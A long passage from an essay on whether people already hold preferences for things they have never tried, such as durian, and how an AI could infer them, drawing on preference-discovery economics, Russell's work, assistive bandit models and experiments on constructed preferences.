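In a later version of the paper, *Preference Discovery* (2018), Alice knows which tastes she still has to learn, and she will give up some enjoyment today to learn one that may bring her more later. She still leaves some goods untried, because she could spend the money on something she knows she likes, and an amount too small to taste would teach her nothing. She is less likely to learn her taste for a good if it is expensive, rare or sold only in large amounts, or if she is poor, impatient or averse to risk. Her remaining mistakes also become more pessimistic as she ages, because trying things corrects the optimistic ones. The 2017 version predicts from this bias that the more experience people have, the less likely they are to choose something new, and the more likely they are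 to be pleasantly surprised when they get it anyway.

This is a strong argument for inferring tastes that people haven't discovered. An assistant that learns only from Alice's purchases may conclude that she has rejected celeriac. Even if it concludes nothing from what she doesn't buy, it will keep filling her basket with what she already buys, so she will go on missing a food she would like. An assistant that could tell from other evidence that she would like celeriac might end that loss by suggesting it once, or by finding a shop that sells half a root so that trying it costs less.

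### Preferences for products that don't exist yet

Delaney and colleagues consider goods that are on sale somewhere. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, extends the idea to things that nobody has made. Simonson was replying to psychologists and marketing researchers who hold that people mostly construct their preferences while choosing, influenced by how the options are described and what else is on offer. Simonson accepts that this often happens, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects a simpler difficulty in judging a quality such as firmness on its own. People are much better at comparing, so they rely on whatever comparison the shop provides.

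The pillow in Simonson's title illustrates this view. A shopper choosing among soft, medium and firm pillows may take the medium one because it is in the middle, and would take a different one if the shop added "extra firm" to the range. Her choice is therefore weak evidence of which pillow suits her neck. After a night on the pillow she will know whether it suits her, and the label will no longer matter much. Simonson holds that such "inherent preferences" exist in a person before anything tests them, and that they have most influence when people actually experience an object. They can concern products "that may not yet exist". Another of Simonson's examples is Nintendo's Wii, the console with the motion-sensing controller, which on this account met a preference that players already had.

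*The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science*, a reply to Simonson, likens inherent preferences to the economists' old idea of a master list of utilities. Simonson's own claim is more cautious than that. He says it is often useful to assume that people are receptive or unreceptive to certain features and combinations of features. Being receptive to something sounds very much like being ready to form a preference for it. Players' enthusiasm for the Wii doesn't show that the preference already existed, since they would have been just as enthusiastic if they had only started to like it when they first played.

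The pillow supports this view better than the Wii does. Much of what determines whether she will like the pillow already exists before she lies down, because her neck has a certain shape and she has slept on pillows all her life.

### The durian as an unknown fact

Some AI researchers describe unknown tastes in nearly the same way as the economists. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from them, uses the durian as an example. Russell had deliberately not tried the fruit and did not know whether he would find it delicious or disgusting. He writes that no amount of thought would settle this, but "there is an empirical fact of the matter", and he could learn more about it by eating some or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate durian. He contrasts this with being unsure which of two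 positions he prefers in the board game Go, where he already has all the information and lacks only the computing power to see where each position leads.

Russell takes the same view of much larger choices. Before watching films of two lives she might lead, a person might not be able to say which she would prefer, but he thinks there is already an answer, "based on who you are now".

A machine could therefore know a person's preference before she does. In the book's example, a robot called Robbie detects that a woman called Harriet has a strong genetic predisposition to despise the flavour of durian, though she has no idea. Harriet can also be confidently wrong. She might avoid durian at all costs until someone slips a little into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. So Robbie can't assume that her actions reflect accurate knowledge of what she likes. He could assume this in the first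 version of Russell's theory, where the human simply acts on her preferences. Harriet could be glad to learn that she likes durian and still be furious with whoever put it in her fruit salad. Russell gives Robbie the milder job of telling her tactfully that she may be mistaken.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, formalizes this with the example of a customer and durian ice cream. Rather than treat her utility function as unknown, the model includes whether she likes durian as an unknown fact about the world. Once that fact is given, her utilities are fixed. The AI can then treat her taste like any other fact it is unsure of, such as tomorrow's weather, and calculate the value of finding out.

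In the previous section's example, A is worth 1 to the person and X is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, so without a taste, X is worth the same as A on average. If the shop lets her taste X first, she will order it if she likes it and A if she doesn't, which is worth 2 on average, so the taste is worth as much to her as a serving of A. Even if she has to buy a full serving of X to find out, she does as well on average on that visit as she would with A, and she can expect to be better off by 1 on every later visit.

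An AI will advise Alice differently if it wrongly assumes that she considered X the one time she chose A. It will then put the chance that she would love X at 14.7%, and will expect a full serving to leave her about 1.4 worse off than A would but to make each later visit about 0.3 better for her. It will therefore recommend the experiment only if she is going to come back at least five times. Such misreadings in effect give the AI Alice's own pessimism about celeriac, and after three of them she would have to come back nearly 200 times.

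### Helping someone who is still learning what she likes

An AI that accepts that people are still learning their own tastes has to interpret their choices more carefully. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, gives the example of a commuter who knows what she thinks of buses but has never used Uber. One morning she takes the bus, expecting to walk to a new job from the next day. During the day she learns that she will stay in her old job for a few more weeks, and she goes home by Uber. An observer who took each choice at face value would conclude that she preferred the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening. But her expectations about the two may not have changed. She may have tried Uber because she now had weeks of commuting ahead, which made it useful to know whether she liked it.

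In Cooke's model, an option's value is the enjoyment a person expects from it now, plus the value of what it will teach her for later choices. So if the shopper buys a durian, an assistant should hesitate before ordering her another, because she may have bought the first only to find out whether she liked it.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a standard puzzle about learning by trial. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and has to balance trying new arms against playing the best one found so far. In the assistive version, the human asks for an arm, and the robot decides which arm to pull, possibly a different one. The human sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests and has to work out from them what she is enjoying.

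If the human already knows her tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, the robot can give her whatever she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected total loss then stays finite however long the game lasts. The same policy can fail badly with a human who is still learning. In their example, one option has a known average payout and the other an unknown one, and a "greedy" human always asks for whichever has seemed better so far. A few disappointing results from the unknown option can put her off it even though it is the better one. The robot then gives her only the known option, because she has requested it most often, and she never sees anything to change her mind. Chan and colleagues show that this can continue forever, with a loss in every later round.

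The robot can solve this by exploring on her behalf. It keeps giving her every arm, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise gives her the one she has requested most. As long as she asks most often for the arm with the best record so far, the average loss per round approaches zero. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that tidies a desk and shows its owner arrangements she "hadn't considered before" and would not have tried.

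They also found that people who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to stay with an arm after a win and switch to another at random after a loss. Someone who does this alone will waste a fixed share of her turns forever. But if every payout is either a win or a loss, each request tells the robot exactly whether she enjoyed the last result, and with that information it can do as well as the best possible player. For an assistant that suggests new foods, a shopper who promptly complains may be more useful than one who politely finishes her plate. (*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who shy away from arms with unpredictable payouts.)

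Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found a similar advantage in watching people learn. Suppose one button usually delivers an apple and another usually delivers a banana. If someone presses a button for the first time and gets an apple, she probably likes apples if she presses it again and probably doesn't if she switches. Whether she switches is informative even if the buttons are so unreliable that each delivers either fruit half the time. Someone who already knew this would press them at random and reveal nothing about her preferences.

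They also tested observers who made wrong assumptions about the learner. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, an observer who knows nothing gives the true one a probability of 4%. After watching a learner 181 times, an observer who assumed that she already knew what she was doing had barely improved on that. Observers who knew that she was learning, but had a wrong setting for how she learned, mostly did much better. For one typical learner, they gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings. The learners were computer simulations, because nobody knows the true reward function of a real person. So the results show that an AI should allow for learning if people learn in roughly this way, but they don't show whether people's tastes already exist to be learned.

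### The brain's reward function as a target

The discovery view becomes more concrete if the preference has a basis in the brain. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin considered the proposal that AI should be aligned with human reward functions. If people learn partly by reinforcement, as many neuroscientists think, then something in the brain must determine which outcomes count as rewarding, as a programmer's reward function does for a machine. That function may settle how a person would respond to things she has never encountered. A child's brain responds to the sweetness of honey the first time she tastes it. If the shopper's brain is likewise already set up to respond to durian, Russell's fact of the matter would be a physical fact about her brain.

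The proposal would give an AI something definite to estimate, and it might cover even unconceived options. But a fixed response in the brain is not obviously a preference. Most people who have never taken heroin have brains that would find it highly rewarding, yet it would be odd to say that they already prefer heroin without knowing it. A defender could answer that the drug's other effects would make their lives much worse, so on balance they prefer to avoid it. That is surely right, but it judges the drug by what they care about in general, so the AI would have to estimate more than the reward function. The reward function may also change with experience, in which case today's function would not determine how the shopper will respond to her tenth durian.

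### Whether there is anything to discover

The economic model assumes that undiscovered preferences exist, so it can't be used to show that they do. One of its axioms is that B is stable. Delaney and colleagues prove that if people have fixed tastes and learn them only by experience, some people will never learn all of theirs. Chan and colleagues make the same assumption when they fix the payouts of every arm before the first round.

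Delaney and colleagues also ran an online experiment, reported in the 2018 version, and its results matched every prediction they tested. Participants left some goods untried, and their remaining errors were mostly underestimates of the goods' value. But the goods were fictitious. The software gave each participant a secret money value for each good and a starting guess that was off by a random amount, then replaced the guess with the true value once she had bought enough of the good. This design had good reasons behind it, since real tastes differ from person to person, fade as people fill up and are hard to observe. The experiment is a fair test of how people explore when there is a fixed value to find. It can't show whether the shopper has a fixed value for durian, because the experimenters assigned the values themselves.

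Experiments with real choices are suggestive at best. Delaney and colleagues cite work by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that breaks the standard rules of rational choice. Repeating the choices did not make people more consistent, but repeating them with feedback on the results did. One would expect this whether experience was uncovering a stable underlying preference or shaping one that had been vague before. The fact that people's choices usually settle down doesn't show which explanation is right either. In the model, choices settle even when Alice is wrong about her tastes, and they would also settle if she had simply got used to what she buys.

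Genetic evidence of the kind Russell imagines would be better, because it concerns something present before Harriet first tastes durian. But Robbie's test would show only that she is disposed to hate durian once she tastes it, not that she hates it now.

The discovery view looks most plausible for likings that would be much the same however the person first encountered the thing. If the shopper would end up loving durian whether she first ate it at a friend's wedding or on a train, it does little harm to say that B contains a number for durian. But if the wedding would have made her love it permanently and the train would have made her dislike it permanently, there is no single number, and the formula for Alice's loss has no definite value to subtract from. Russell acknowledges this difficulty, writing that the plasticity of human preferences, the fact that experience can change them, is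 a serious philosophical challenge to the whole idea of provably beneficial AI.

Even if she has no existing preference about celeriac, a woman who would have loved it has missed many good dinners. That is a reason to tell her about it, but not a reason to say that her present preferences are unsatisfied.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how little of this dispute is about what will happen. The post *preferences are confusing* argues that people mostly don't know their own preferences and can't reliably find them by introspection. Its example is durian, which its author had recently eaten for the first time. Before you taste a food that unfamiliar, the post argues, introspection can hardly give you a better estimate of whether you'll like it than the share of foods you have liked in the past, though you might learn more from people with similar tastes. Food is the easy case, because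 you know at once whether you like it. It can take months to work out whether you like your job, and it may be hard to tell whether the job or the mould in your flat is making you unhappy.

A commenter agrees with most of this but doesn't find it confusing, since "you often lack a meaningful preference for stuff you've never encountered before". The commenter says people often lack a meaningful preference about many familiar things too, and that in complicated cases they have to do some work to decide what they prefer.

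Both views allow the same prediction about whether the shopper will like durian, but they differ on whether she could be mistaken about herself in turning it down. According to the post, she already has a preference she doesn't know about, so an AI with a good forecast could treat her "no, thank you" as a mistake. The commenter thinks there may be nothing yet for her to be mistaken about, and that her refusal may be her only preference in the matter.

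## The view that only what follows from existing concerns counts

A middle position is that a person has a preference about an option she has never considered if and only if that preference follows from concerns she already has. Most people have never considered whether they would mind a scorpion in the bedroom, but it would be odd to say they have no preference, because they want to sleep safely and a scorpion makes that less likely. On this view, a person who has never considered durian doesn't already like it, even if an AI could forecast perfectly that she will.

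The scorpion example comes from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), where the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx uses it to introduce what he calls the value generalization problem. An AI could be right about every value that a person's behaviour reveals and still be wrong about the rest. The problem grows with the AI's abilities. A program that only picks the next song needs to be right about a person's taste in songs, but one that could cause or prevent disasters needs to be right about their preferences over events that nobody has lived through.

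Statistics can fill some of the gap. Spotify can predict whether de Font-Reaulx will enjoy a band he has never heard, using his listening history and data on other people. But he thinks many situations are too personal for other people's data to help much, and there are no data on unprecedented events. People can still infer preferences in such cases. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, although he has never dealt with the man. He infers this from the cousin's other wishes, since the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and uninjured.

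### Inferring values from other values

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. De Font-Reaulx points out that similar reasoning leads from one value to another. If Miriam doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, an AI can infer that she values being vaccinated. If it sees her get vaccinated, it can also infer that she doesn't want the flu. She values being vaccinated instrumentally, as a means, and values intrinsically whatever she wants for its own sake.

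A reward function that only gives each outcome a number leaves out these connections. An AI that watched Miriam at the clinic might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no reason to expect her to welcome a seat away from a coughing passenger too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that a preference is only an ordering of two options, and that an AI that doesn't know the reasons behind it is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse. People make such inferences all the time, and *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether language models do too or pick up only shallow preferences.

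De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o to a person:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The intrinsic value of o is r(o), and each xᵢ is something that o makes more or less likely. Impact measures how much difference o makes to the person's expected value through x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The sign ¬ means "not", and P gives the person's own probabilities. The first bracket is what she expects if o happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't.

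Suppose a company brings out a new kind of flu vaccine that Miriam has never heard of. Having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and the vaccine would cut her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. With x standing for having the flu, the impact is

[(−100 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.9)] − [(−100 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7)] = −10 − (−30) = +20

If she doesn't mind the jab itself, r is 0 and the vaccine is worth +20 to her. If she hates needles so much that r is −25, the vaccine is worth −5 and she would rather risk the flu. If she is already immune, the vaccine doesn't change her risk and the impact is 0.

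The probabilities have to describe the vaccine's effects rather than what merely correlates with it. If doctors offered it mainly during outbreaks, vaccinated people might catch the flu more often than unvaccinated people, but that would be no reason for Miriam to avoid it. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks how likely she would be to catch the flu if someone intervened to vaccinate her.

Miriam can't have an opinion about how well a vaccine works if she has never heard of it, so the 0.1 must be what she would believe after reading the leaflet. Even this easy case adds a fact to her present state of mind, but she could work out the rest herself from what she already wants.

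De Font-Reaulx says that cognitive neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that the mind calculates expected values in roughly this way. That is a reason to think Miriam will value the vaccine once she hears about it, but not that she has already calculated its value. On a fairly standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasoning process, conscious or not, generates an instrumental desire. Strictly, then, she has no instrumental desire for the vaccine until she has reasoned her way to it. The middle position has to count preferences a person could easily derive, such as the shopper's implicit preference for the cheaper peanuts.

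There is a good argument for counting preferences that follow from a person's existing concerns. The encyclopedia reports a calculation by the philosopher John Pollock, who compared two ways a brain might store what a person wants. It could store about three hundred basic desires and work out preferences as needed, or it could store the preferences pair by pair, which would take at least a billion billion entries. Pollock concluded that desires must be basic and preferences derived from them. If so, nearly all of a person's preferences have never crossed their mind, and excluding those would leave people with hardly any.

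### What the formula gives for durian

Now suppose someone offers the shopper a free spoonful of durian at a party. It won't affect her health, and nobody minds whether she takes it. Nothing else she cares about changes, so every impact is 0 and the formula reduces to

V(durian) = r(durian)

But the AI didn't know r(durian). It could be +10 or −10 without changing anything else the AI knows about her.

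One could reply that she cares about pleasure and that durian is a means to it. Psychological hedonists believe that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake, so for them r(durian) is 0 and all of durian's value lies in its impact. But the impact still depends on an unknown number, the chance that she would enjoy the spoonful. P stands for her own beliefs, and she expects from the smell to be disgusted, so under P the impact is negative. If the AI uses the true chance instead, it has to find that chance somewhere other than in her values.

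The method therefore covers instrumental value but not new tastes. De Font-Reaulx claims more for it, writing that the connections between our values make them "predictable over arbitrary outcomes". But those connections allow predictions only once the AI knows what a person values for its own sake, and the formula can't derive one intrinsic value from another. His list of things people value includes fast cars, burgers, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Knowing that someone cares about tigers does little to predict whether they like burgers. Spotify's forecasts, which he treats as a case where statistics already work, are much closer to the durian problem.

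His definition of a value also covers more than his method can find. A person's valuation of an outcome, he writes, is "how the agent would judge the outcome if they encountered it", and he adds that people can therefore value things they have never thought about. By that definition, the shopper already values durian if she would judge it delicious when she ate it. So the definition, like the discovery view, treats anything a person would like on encountering it as something they already value, while the method can find only values that follow from their other values. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as encountering something. A person would judge a scorpion much the same whether they found it or only heard that it was in the room, but the shopper would judge durian revolting when she smelled it and perhaps delicious when she tasted it. The middle position needs a narrower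 definition, such as how she would judge an outcome on learning its effects on the things she already cares about.

In a later talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) gives up the idea that anything simply has intrinsic or instrumental value. He now treats the brain's reward signals as evidence about "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind estimates and tries to get more of, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. The pleasure of a first mouthful would then be evidence about durian's basic value. He defines basic value by its role in motivating people and leaves open whether anything in the world makes their estimates accurate, so this need not be a return to the discovery view. In his example, Kurt organizes his whole life around holiness, and we can explain everything Kurt does even if holiness does not exist. If nothing makes the shopper's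 estimate of durian right or wrong, the mouthful changes the estimate without revealing a fact.

### General tastes and particular products

The middle position could perhaps reach durian by counting the shopper's general tastes among her existing concerns. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift suggest something similar for consumer goods. They doubt Simonson's claim that players had a preference for the Wii's motion-sensitive remote before they came across it, and think players more likely had a strong disposition towards lifelike play. *The Synthesis of Preference* calls this kind of broad quality, which many products can offer, a meta-attribute. Comfort and speed are other examples. Similarly, a child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet foods that shows up as a preference for chocolate over broccoli once she has tasted both.

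Getting a vaccine is a means to avoiding the flu, but eating chocolate is itself an instance of eating something sweet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "realizer desire" for a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one wants. De Font-Reaulx's formula tracks causes and effects, so it would need an extra term for cases like this.

It is harder to say whether the child already prefers chocolate. If someone tells her that it is sweet, she will want some at once. But she wants something sweet, and may well spit the chocolate out if it turns out to be 90% cocoa. A general taste leads someone to want a product for only one of its qualities, but they respond to all of them together when they first try it.

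Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a model that makes this precise. A person's preferences depend on whichever properties of the options motivate her at the time, and on a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of those properties. In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks the combinations like this:

sweet and healthy > healthy only > sweet only > neither

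When she considers both health and sweetness, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If she considers only sweetness, she prefers the sweet one, though the weighing relation hasn't changed.

The weighing relation ranks whole combinations of properties, and the model doesn't require that adding a property the shopper likes always improves an option. Her liking for sweet, creamy food therefore doesn't determine how she ranks something sweet, creamy and foul-smelling. The flavour of durian also can't motivate her before she has tasted it. Tasting it introduces a new property, which may change her preference even if the weighing relation stays the same. In that case, she already had the relation but not the new preference, a distinction similar to Audi's between a disposition to believe and a belief.

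Kivetz and colleagues describe dispositions similarly, as something that may lie behind preferences that "emerge when products are first experienced or encountered". They also think a disposition often determines only the direction of a preference. Someone who wants a faster computer, for example, will probably work out how many processor cores they want only while shopping. And they admit that it is currently hard to test whether a disposition or something in the shop produced a particular choice. After the Wii sold well, it was easy to say that players had been disposed towards lifelike play, but it would have been just as easy to explain a failure by saying that they were disposed to stay on the sofa.

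The shopper's general tastes affect how likely she is to like durian, and an AI can reasonably use them when deciding what to suggest. But they don't give her a preference for it now.

### When an inference passes through a false belief

Miriam's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose she has heard a rumour that the new vaccine gives people the flu, and thinks the vaccine would raise her risk from 0.3 to 0.5. The impact is then −50 − (−30), or −20, whereas the true figures give +20. For predicting what she will do, −20 is the right figure. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do in such cases. He asks, for example, whether it should help a person smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health.

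The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man who wants a gin and tonic picks up a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin. Williams holds that the man has no reason to drink it, even though he thinks he does and his belief would explain why he drank it. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on the mistake, but he would want gin anyway. In the same way, Miriam's wish to avoid the vaccine depends on the rumour, but she would want to avoid the flu even if she had never heard it.

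When a derived preference rests on a false belief, the AI can go back to the concern behind it. In Miriam's case, that means telling her the rumour is false. This requires much less of the AI than working out what she would want if she were fully informed. It also doesn't give the AI permission to do more. A household robot that finds a scorpion in her bedroom may remove it without waking her, but it may not vaccinate her in her sleep, however sure it is of the +20.

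Concerns can't always be neatly separated from beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which people acquire new intrinsic desires by association. For example, a baby who is fed and changed when its mother is there comes to want her there for her own sake. A smoker who started because of a false belief might likewise have come to want cigarettes for their own sake, and correcting the belief would then change the impact but not r.

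The shopper may also have a false belief, since she assumes that durian tastes the way it smells. Williams allows that someone can have a reason to do something without knowing it, if she is unaware of a fact that would move her to do it. The fact must be fairly closely relevant to what she does, and he thinks this relevance has to do with whether her ignorance helps explain her behaviour. The shopper's ignorance of the taste helps explain why she turns durian down. So if she would love it, her present desire for delicious food may already give her a reason to eat it.

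This supports part of the discovery view. But people often have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to, so having a reason to eat durian is not the same as preferring it. The AI would also need separate evidence that she would love the taste.

### How far a chain of inference can run

Suppose an AI tells a woman that she is against a new tariff on lithium. The tariff would make batteries more expensive, so the city would delay buying electric buses. Diesel buses would keep idling outside her flat, and her son's asthma would not improve. If the AI is 90% sure of each of these four steps, and they are independent, it should be only about 66% sure of the whole chain. With ten such steps, it should be about 35% sure.

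Better evidence could fix that, but even if every step were certain, it would be strange to say she had been against the tariff all along. She has read about it in the newspaper without any irritation. She is certainly concerned for her son, and she would probably oppose the tariff if someone took her through the steps, but she has not yet formed that opposition.

Even a short chain of inference can fail when an option affects more than one concern. The tariff might also save her sister's job, and the formula would add that to the effect on her son's asthma as if she had a set rate for trading one against the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people sometimes neither prefer one of two very different things nor value them equally. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy where one faces a serious risk of poverty and moving somewhere with material security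 but no political freedom. If her concerns don't settle how her son's health compares with her sister's job, they don't imply a preference about the tariff, even though the formula gives a number.

Thinking something through can also change the concerns a person started with. Williams notes that someone who imagines an outcome more concretely may stop wanting it, and that imagination can create new desires. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He thinks this vagueness does no harm to his theory, and he is surely right about how people reason. But the vagueness is more awkward for an AI that has to stop somewhere and act. The AI could sensibly stop at the point where further inference would change what the person cares about, rather than just work out how to get it.

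Williams's example of Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James, shows the difference between inferring a desire and creating one. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. A moving enough speech might still make him want to. An AI that gave that speech would have created the desire, so it couldn't fairly claim to have inferred what he wanted.

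## The view that preferences are made when the option is met

Many psychologists think people often form preferences on the spot, simply because they have to choose or answer a question. On this view, a shopper who has never tasted durian may have no preference about it for an AI to infer.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review of two decades of research, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to compare theories of value. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which suggests that a value is like body temperature, something that exists and that people report as well as they can. Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis treats tastes this way. The second calls pitches as they are, as if people knew their values the way they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them,"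 which suggests that people form their values when they have to state them. Slovic sides with the third umpire, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Simple preferences, such as a shopper's wish to pay less for the same peanuts, aren't in doubt.

### Experiments in which the question shapes the answer

In one of the best-known experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas pairs of bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet when the experimenters asked for the lowest price at which they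 would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

If choices and prices both reflect a ranking that people already have, the two should agree. But an AI that learned from these people's choices would infer that about half of them preferred the safer bet, while one that learned from their prices would infer that nearly all preferred the long shot.

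Economists tried hard to eliminate these "preference reversals". In 1979 Plott and David Grether listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, including that people might behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the study, but the reversals remained.

A defender of existing preferences could say that the choices are accurate and the prices are not. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found some support for this. They also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. In nearly two-thirds of the reversals, the only fault was that people had overpriced the long shot. They chose the cash over the bet even though the cash was less than the price they had put on the bet. But choices can be distorted too. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% took the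 one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which method measured what people really preferred.

Two later experiments did eliminate reversals, in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people can escape such penalties by settling on either ranking, so their consistency doesn't show that they discovered a ranking they already had.

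Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, shifted people's valuations with random numbers. They showed 55 MBA students six ordinary products and asked whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might really have to buy. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 among those in the bottom fifth. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points out that, since the numbers are random, the two groups must have had much the same tastes.

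Keyboards are familiar, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an experience that was new to people. They played 132 people, mostly students, an unpleasant 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and did not ask a third group either question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds. In a further experiment, people bid against one another in small groups. The bids within each group moved closer together, but towards a price that depended on the number its members had started with.

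These people had already heard the noise when they priced it. On the discovery view, hearing it should have been enough for them to know what avoiding it was worth to them, but apparently it wasn't.

However, the random numbers seem to have changed how people turned their likes and dislikes into money, while leaving the likes and dislikes mostly unchanged. In another of the experiments, 90 students priced the noise after seeing an amount taken from their social security numbers, then ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. The random amount changed their prices but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise. Similarly, more than 95% of the MBA students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball. An AI deciding whether the durian is worth an extra $10 would have to account for this effect, but one predicting only whether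 the shopper would enjoy durian more than mango could perhaps ignore it.

Survey researchers have even found opinions about things that don't exist. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that when they asked Americans about an imaginary Public Affairs Act, about a third gave an opinion. That fell to about one in ten when interviewers first made it clear that people could say they had no opinion. Nobody can have had a preference about the act before the interview, but in the data these answers look just like opinions about real laws.

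Sturgis and Smith repeated the experiment in Britain. They report in *Fictitious issues revisited* that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to answer, while those who knew more about it were less likely to. Respondents seem to work out what the question probably means and then answer in their own terms, guided by party loyalties and current debates, so Sturgis and Smith reject the idea that people answer at random. The opinions are new but draw on concerns people already had. An AI that asks about unconsidered options could avoid many such answers by making "I have no view" an easy reply and recording it.

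### Stable preferences can be constructed too

Simonson's case for "inherent" preferences relies partly on the natural idea that a preference that stays the same must have been there all along. The shopper's feelings about a pillow, for example, will settle after a few nights, whatever the label said.

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that theories of construction are compatible with stable preferences, and that researchers in the field had already studied the conditions that produce stability. A person might construct the same preference each time she is asked, because she uses the same method and starts from the same concerns. Similarly, few people know offhand what 17 times 24 is, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408.

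They also find the word "inherent" unclear. It could mean that the shopper has a ranking of pillows in her head, that her neck will be comfortable on some pillows and not on others, or only that she will end up with a settled opinion. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Their most serious objection to Simonson is that construction can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, sleeping on the pillow is not a neutral test, because a shopper who spent an hour choosing it may sleep better on it than someone who found it in a hotel.

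In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied how new preferences become stable. Their example is an expectant father shopping for a pushchair. He notices that some are heavy and some are light, but he doesn't know whether to want a heavy one for stability or a light one for easy steering. A mother who has owned a heavy one is certain that she wants a light one.

The experiment also used unpleasant noises, because nobody had shopped for them before. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points, and the points largely determined what participants earned. The 84 students were first introduced to the noises in one of four ways. One group only read descriptions, and another also heard the noises. The other two groups chose between pairs and heard the noise they chose. One of these groups had an obvious best option in each pair, and the other faced real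 trade-offs. All the students then compared ten new noises, two at a time. Preferences settled fastest among those who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making choices and repeating them also made preferences more stable. So people can acquire a firm preference partly by having to choose, and the firmness of a preference is poor evidence that they had it before.

The circumstances in which a preference is constructed can also have a lasting influence on it. Suppose a shop sells products A and B, then adds a third that is worse in every way than A but not than B. This tends to make A more popular, an effect called asymmetric dominance. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports two experiments suggesting that people in this position also learn to give more weight to A's strengths, and keep doing so in later choices. An AI that saw only the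 later choices would see consistent preferences and have no reason to suspect that the third product had influenced them. But some constructed preferences don't last. In other experiments, the importance people gave to different features shifted to support the option they were about to choose, and six to eight weeks later had returned nearly to where it started. This seems to show that people have a baseline, which constructing a preference shifts only temporarily.

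### When the test changes the thing it tests

If the shopper enjoys her first mouthful of durian, it doesn't follow that she liked it all along. Someone could accept all these experiments and still make that inference, but a debate in metaphysics shows why it is invalid.

Philosophers used to explain dispositions with a simple formula. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, puts it roughly like this:

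x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t.

A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Similarly, the shopper likes durian if she would enjoy it when she tasted it.

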